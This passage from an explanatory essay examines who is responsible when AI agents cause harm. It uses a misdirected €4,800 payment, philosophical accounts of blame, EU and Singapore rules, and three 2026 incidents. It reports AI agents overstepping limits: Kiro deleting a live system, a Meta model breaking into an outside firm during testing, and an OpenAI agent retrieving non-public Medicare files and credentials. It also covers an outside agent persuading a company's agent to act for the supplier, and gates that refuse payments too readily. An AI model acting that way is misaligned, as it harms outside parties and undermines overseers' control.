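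For stronger evidence, the investigator could run a controlled test, giving the same model the same text 50 times, then removing the suspicious sentence and running it another 50 times. If the false account appeared in 30 of the first 50 runs and in none of the others, the sentence almost certainly caused it. A single rerun would be weak evidence because, as the agencies note, a model can respond differently to prompts that appear identical. The test is possible only if the company has kept the complete input and settings and can still run the exact model version.

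## Who is responsible when an approved action causes harm?

In the disputed payment, every agent did its job, but the €4,800 went to a thief because someone had altered the ledger. The thief is to blame and owes the money back, but it can be recovered from him only if someone finds him. Until then, the supplier remains unpaid, because sending money to a thief doesn't normally settle a debt.

The invoice company therefore bears the loss first. It can pass the loss on only if someone else is *liable*, meaning legally obliged to compensate it. Liability is separate from blame. A manufacturer may have to pay for damage from a faulty product even if its staff were careful, and an employer may have to pay for an employee's mistake.

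### What each party controlled and could have known

It is hard to blame someone for an outcome they could not control or could not foresee. The table applies both tests to the parties that helped make the payment possible.

| Party | What it controls | What it can know beforehand | In the disputed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's training and general reliability | How often the model errs in tests | The model copied the number correctly |
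| Runtime builder | How the software enforces permissions and approvals | Faults that testing would reveal | The gate and the fingerprint check worked |
| Deploying organisation | Which tasks agents get, and who may edit the ledger | That thieves alter supplier records | A single login could change an account number |
| Policy author | The limits and conditions in the gate | Which cases the rules leave out | No rule asked when the number had last changed |
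| Human approver | One decision | Whatever the screen shows | The policy sent this payment to nobody |
| Tool provider (the bank) | What the payment service checks | Whether the payee's name fits the account | Depends on whether the bank gave a warning |

The company has the weakest excuse because fraud with altered bank details is a familiar risk to accounts departments, and the company decided who could edit the ledger. It could have required a second person to confirm each change. The policy author could also have written a rule to hold payments to any account that had changed in the past 60 days. From the unpaid supplier's point of view, the company is also responsible for that omission, because the author was writing rules on its behalf.

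The bank's liability depends on what it told the executor. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer to check whether the payee's name matches the account number. If the bank failed to run a required check, the company may be able to recover the money from it. If the bank reported a mismatch but nobody had programmed the executor to act on such warnings, the company had the information and didn't use it.

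Other facts would change the answer. If the runtime had let someone alter the account number after approval, the runtime's builder would have failed at the one thing it controlled. If the model had made up the number, the model's developer would be partly responsible for the error, but the company knew that models invent details and had added a verifier for that reason.

### The responsibility gap

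The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that nobody could justly be held responsible for what some learning machines do. People are responsible for a machine's behaviour, in his account, only if they know enough about it and can control it. A machine that learns acquires rules that no programmer wrote, so its makers and operators can't predict what it will do. Matthias thought society was unlikely to give up such machines and would have to face this gap in responsibility.

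He had in mind machines that keep learning while in use. The preparer's model may not learn from the invoices it reads, but his argument still partly applies, because nobody can predict how a language model will respond to every possible text.

However, responsibility doesn't require that much foresight. The company can't predict which invoices the preparer will misread, but it knows there will be some, and it can measure how many and cap the loss on each. In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, Deborah Johnson (2015) replied to arguments like Matthias's that whether a responsibility gap appears depends on the choices people make about who must answer for a technology.

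In 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom the airline's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The claim was small and the decision doesn't bind other courts, but the reasoning would apply equally well to a payment agent.

Perhaps nobody deserves blame if a company tested its agents thoroughly, limited the payments they could make and followed expert advice, but one of them still caused harm in a way the tests gave no reason to expect. A law can still make the company pay for the harm, on the grounds that it chose to use the agents and profits from them.

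### The problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), Dennis Thompson described a different difficulty, which he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the outcome. Each can plausibly say that their own part was minor. This problem can arise even when no unpredictable machine is involved.

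He proposed asking whether each official's acts or omissions helped cause the outcome, and whether the official acted in ignorance or under compulsion. An official can't escape responsibility by saying that someone else would have done the same, and ignorance is a poor excuse for someone who ought to have known. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that can punish someone who had no real part in the decision, and he rejected blaming the whole group, because that lets each member escape responsibility.

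Thompson's method works well for the disputed payment because one omission stands out, the lack of a second check on changes to the ledger. It works less well when everyone's choices were reasonable but combined badly. For such cases, ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies recommend an established way of investigating accidents, Causal Analysis using System Theory, which looks for causes in the design of the whole system and not only in the part that failed. Someone then has to be in charge of that design, or nobody will have the job of fixing the causes that investigators find.

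### Do more roles clarify responsibility or spread it?

Separate records for each agent help an investigator find which step caused an error, but having more roles also makes it easier for owners to shift blame. The preparer's owner can say the verifier should have caught the mistake, and the verifier's owner can say the ledger was wrong. In the disputed payment, the owners of all four agents could truthfully say their agent had worked, because the fault was in a ledger that none of them was in charge of.

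Adding roles clarifies responsibility if each role's owner has the power to change it and one person also answers for the whole. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes how the accounting firm PwC Singapore uses three agents to draft parts of internal reports. A risk team advises on controls, a technical team builds and monitors the system, and the people who use the drafts must check them. A "use case owner" remains accountable overall for responsible use of the application and for ensuring human oversight. PwC supplied this example itself, and the example doesn't show how well the arrangement worked after a serious mistake.

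A person's blame also doesn't decrease when others share it. If two drivers both run a red light and collide, neither is less at fault because of the other, though their shares of the compensation have to add up to 100%.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system does most of the work but a person remains formally in charge, that person can be wrongly blamed for a failure. This protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

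One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Much of the later discussion focused on the pilots' mistakes, but the automation had suddenly returned control to them in confusing conditions, and years of relying on it had left them little practice at flying by hand.

This could happen to an employee who approves payments at the invoice company. If the policy had sent her the disputed payment, she would have seen a draft that matched the ledger, possibly as her fiftieth request of the day. The company could later say truthfully that a human had approved the payment, but that would explain little about why the money went missing.

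Elish's argument still allows that the person nearest an accident may be at fault. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. US investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly. Prosecutors charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had failed at a task she could have done, so she wasn't merely a scapegoat. But prosecutors didn't charge Uber, which had designed a job in which a person watches a machine for hours with almost nothing to do.

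Judging an approver fairly requires knowing whether she had the time, information and authority to refuse. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers override an agent and how long they take over each decision. These figures can help a company notice that a reviewer is overloaded, but they could also become evidence against her if the company collects them and changes nothing.

### Three disputes from 2026

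In 2026, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI each had to explain publicly what an AI agent or model had done. These cases show how companies allocate fault in practice, though they are not exact parallels to the payment because nobody outside the companies had approved the actions.

| | Amazon: outage involving Kiro | Meta: break-in during a test | OpenAI: Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who configured the system? | Amazon staff | Irregular, a testing company, according to Meta | OpenAI |
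| Who noticed? | Amazon's statement does not say | Irregular | OpenAI, about two months later |
| Who made it public? | The *Financial Times* | *The Information*, then Meta on the same day | Australia's prime minister |
| Who accepted fault? | Amazon blamed "user error" | Meta blamed Irregular | OpenAI apologised |

In December 2025, an outage affected AWS Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending. The *Financial Times* later reported that the outage had lasted 13 hours and that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make the changes that caused it. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the report described agents that had an operator's permissions and did not need a second person's review.

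Amazon replied that the cause was "misconfigured access controls—not AI", and that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same result. It described the outage as extremely limited and denied the *Financial Times*'s claim that a second event had affected AWS. PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* reports that Amazon also said Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that users configure what it may do. A senior employee had told the *Financial Times* that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable", according to The Stack.

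Both explanations can be true, since an agent can choose a destructive action that overly broad permissions allow. Even if the cause was "user error", the fault lies within Amazon, because the user was an Amazon engineer and Amazon built the agent and set the access rules. But the phrase shifts attention from a product Amazon sells to a person who used it, which is the pattern Elish described.

Amazon's remedy included mandatory peer review for access to its live systems, a change to the process that didn't rely on engineers being more careful. The change isn't an admission of fault, and US courts generally don't accept later repairs as proof of negligence, partly so that companies aren't afraid to make them. Amazon called AI's involvement a coincidence. Gizmodo objected that a person could have made the same error but, in this case, didn't. Settling the dispute would require comparing how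 often agents and people cause outages per change, and Amazon's statement doesn't include those figures.

On 5 August 2026, Meta said that one of its models had broken into an outside company's systems during a security test. Griffin and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that Meta attributed the model's internet access to "a misconfiguration by Irregular", the company running the test. Irregular had told Meta about the incident. It publicly confirmed that the cause was a problem with the test environment that Anthropic had already disclosed, and it promised to publish advice on safe testing. It neither accepted nor rejected Meta's account of who was at fault.

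Anthropic had described the same problem as "a misunderstanding between our evaluation partner and us", which divides the fault between two parties, whereas Meta had blamed only one. Which account is fairer depends on who had agreed to ensure the tests were cut off from the internet, which neither statement makes clear. But Meta had chosen the contractor and supplied the model, and could have asked for proof of isolation before the test began. A developer can also look for such incidents itself. Anthropic found its own by reviewing 141,006 test runs, according to *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026).

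**OpenAI.** On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a statistics website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It was researching spending on medicines in an internal test, without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records. The deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Much of the anger concerned what OpenAI did afterwards. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from documents tabled in parliament:

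- **By 12 August:** OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident while reviewing old test and training runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emailed a mailbox that Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public.
- **11 September:** The agency's staff first dealt with the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September:** They confirmed that the weakness existed.
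- **Nine days after the email:** The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials learned of it.

ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts". The notice was still inaccurate after four weeks of checking. OpenAI's email said there was no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, but its later public statement listed credentials among the things the agent had retrieved, according to the summary in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

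At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), he said OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and support compulsory breach reporting. Services Australia also had some part in the delay, since it decided how often to check the mailbox OpenAI had chosen and when to tell the rest of the government.

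OpenAI also said that its models "took actions we did not intend". The lack of intent may matter to whether anyone committed a crime, which a government task force is considering, but it doesn't affect who should have warned Services Australia. OpenAI ran the agent, held the records, and knew of the access about a month before Services Australia did. A company can be at fault for what it does after discovering an incident, even if it couldn't have foreseen the incident.

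### What current rules assign

The EU's AI Act divides duties between the *provider*, which develops an AI system or has it developed, and the *deployer*, which uses it. For high-risk systems, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. The provider must design the system so that those people can understand its limits, avoid trusting it too much, and override or stop it. This answers part of Elish's worry, because a deployer can't meet its duty by appointing an overseer who has no power to intervene. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system can also take on the provider's duties.

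Like the Act's logging duties, these duties don't apply yet and wouldn't cover agents that only pay suppliers. The Act also doesn't decide who compensates a victim. A company that breaks these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, but the victim doesn't receive the fine. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025.

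The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers compensation for damage caused by defective products, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It is due to apply to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume a defect or a causal link that is likely. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the whole product. The victim can then claim the full amount from either, without having to work out how responsibility is divided between them.

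The invoice company could not claim under the directive, however, because only individuals can. They can claim for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used solely for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. If an agent deleted someone's family photographs, that person might have a claim. A business that loses €4,800 to a thief must rely on its contracts, the rules for banks and the general law on negligence.

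Singapore's framework is guidance and not law. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, a law firm's note, describes it as a best-practice guide. Its basic position is that the organisations that deploy agents, and the humans who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. IMDA suggests how to divide the work inside an organisation:

- **Leaders** set the permitted uses and the limits on agents' access to data.
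- **Product teams** design, test and monitor the agents.
- **Security teams** set minimum safeguards and test them with simulated attacks.
- **Users** follow the rules, complete their training and report faults.

IMDA recommends that contracts with outside suppliers set out each side's obligations. If a supplier can't provide controls such as logs of tool calls or a separate identity for each agent, the deployer should consider another supplier or give the agent less to do. This advice is useful for preventing disputes, but IMDA names both the organisation and its human overseers as accountable without saying how to divide the consequences between them. An organisation could use that omission to blame the overseer.

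### Does a verifier's acceptance shift responsibility?

Suppose the invoice company's purchasing department owns the preparer and its finance department owns the verifier. Purchasing might argue that once the verifier has accepted a draft, finance is responsible for any mistake.

The earlier example of 1,000 drafts, with a share w = 10% wrong and a share m = 20% of those missed, suggests otherwise. If each wrong payment loses €4,800, the expected loss is

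1,000 × w × m × €4,800 = €96,000.

Halving either w or m would save €48,000. If acceptance moved all responsibility to finance, purchasing would have no financial reason to spend even €1,000 on a better preparer. If all responsibility stayed with purchasing, finance would have no reason to improve the verifier. It makes more sense for each department to answer for its own error rate.

Company accounts already work roughly like this. Directors remain responsible for the accounts after an auditor has approved them, and the auditor answers separately for a careless audit. How responsibility is divided should still depend on what each side told the other. If the preparer had trouble reading a scan and didn't report it, more of the fault lies with purchasing. If it reported the problem and the verifier accepted the draft anyway, more lies with finance. Fault is easier to judge when the verifier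 can't edit drafts, as in Nguyen and Tran's runtime, because the preparer made every change.

There is no general rule yet for dividing responsibility between the owners of AI agents. The calculation also assumes that both departments can reduce their errors at a reasonable cost. If only one can, it should carry more of the responsibility.

### Who answers for agents created by other agents?

L3M's tree of grants leads from every helper agent back to a person. At the invoice company, that person might be Marta, who typed one sentence about an invoice and didn't know the preparer would create ten helpers. She can answer for her request, but the company should answer for the helpers because it decided whether agents may create other agents, how many, and for how long.

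IMDA recommends tying each agent's identity to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. Tying it to a supervising agent works only if that agent also has a human owner. Otherwise, tracing a harmful action could lead only to a supervising agent that has since been shut down. A runtime can prevent this by copying the owner's name to every new agent and blocking the creation of any agent without an owner. IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems have trouble with agents that create other agents, and ASD's ACSC adds that operators can't always see when agents do this.

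Responsibility is harder to assign if the packaging supplier's agent persuades the company's preparer to create a helper that checks on late payments. The helper uses the company's permissions to serve the supplier's purpose. If it leaks the ledger, the company is responsible to the people whose data it exposed, because the company granted the access. The supplier's liability to the company may depend on whether its agent's request was honest and whether a court would treat that request as the supplier's own.

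### Who answers for a harmful refusal?

A gate can also cause harm by blocking a payment that it should have allowed. EU law partly settles who is responsible. A business that pays another business late owes interest at a rate at least eight percentage points above the European Central Bank's reference rate, plus a fixed €40, even if its own gate caused the delay. At a total rate of 10%, a company that paid €4,800 thirty days late would owe about €39 in interest plus the €40.

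The supplier's real loss may be much larger, for example if it can't pay its staff. It is often unclear who inside the company should answer for that. The gate followed its policy, the policy's author was trying to prevent theft, and no employee decided what to do with this particular invoice. Policy authors and approvers will tend to refuse too much, because an approver who lets one theft through can expect to be blamed personally, while forty suppliers who were paid late may never appear in any report on the gate.

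IMDA recommends that agents fail closed, meaning that they don't act, if they can't reach the human who should approve an action. This is sensible for most payments because they can wait a day, but it could be dangerous when an agent orders medicine for a hospital. Whoever chooses the default should also have to ensure that someone is available to review refusals within a deadline that suits the action. The log should list that person as the owner of the refusal, as it would list an approver for a payment.

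### How does responsibility divide across organisations?

The invoice company might rent its runtime from a vendor that uses another company's model. The contract will probably limit how much the invoice company can recover from the vendor. If the vendor charges €200 a month and caps its liability at one year's fees, it would owe at most €2,400, half of the missing money, even if it caused the whole loss. The invoice company can accept that if it has planned for it, but such a low cap gives the vendor little financial reason to prevent large losses.

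Knowing who owns an agent doesn't always settle who is responsible for a fault. The security company Wing argues in an article contributed to The Hacker News that accountability for third-party agents is "clearly defined" because the vendor owns the agent. Yet everyone agreed that the model in the August incident was Meta's, and Meta still blamed Irregular for the fault. Either the agent or the environment it runs in can fail, and different companies may control them.

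Keeping each vendor's agents within that vendor's own software can reduce disputes over responsibility. The drug company MSD does this by default, according to IMDA, because agents may not have been tested across several platforms. This restriction also makes it easier to tell whose system failed. However, it prevents agents from doing work that spans two vendors' systems, and such work is often the reason for buying them.

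Contracts can settle in advance who confirms that a test is isolated, who watches it and who reports a problem, but they bind only the companies that sign them. The company that Meta's model broke into had no say in the agreement between Meta and Irregular, and Services Australia had no part in OpenAI's test. Only a law can set a deadline for notifying outsiders like these and specify who must notify them.
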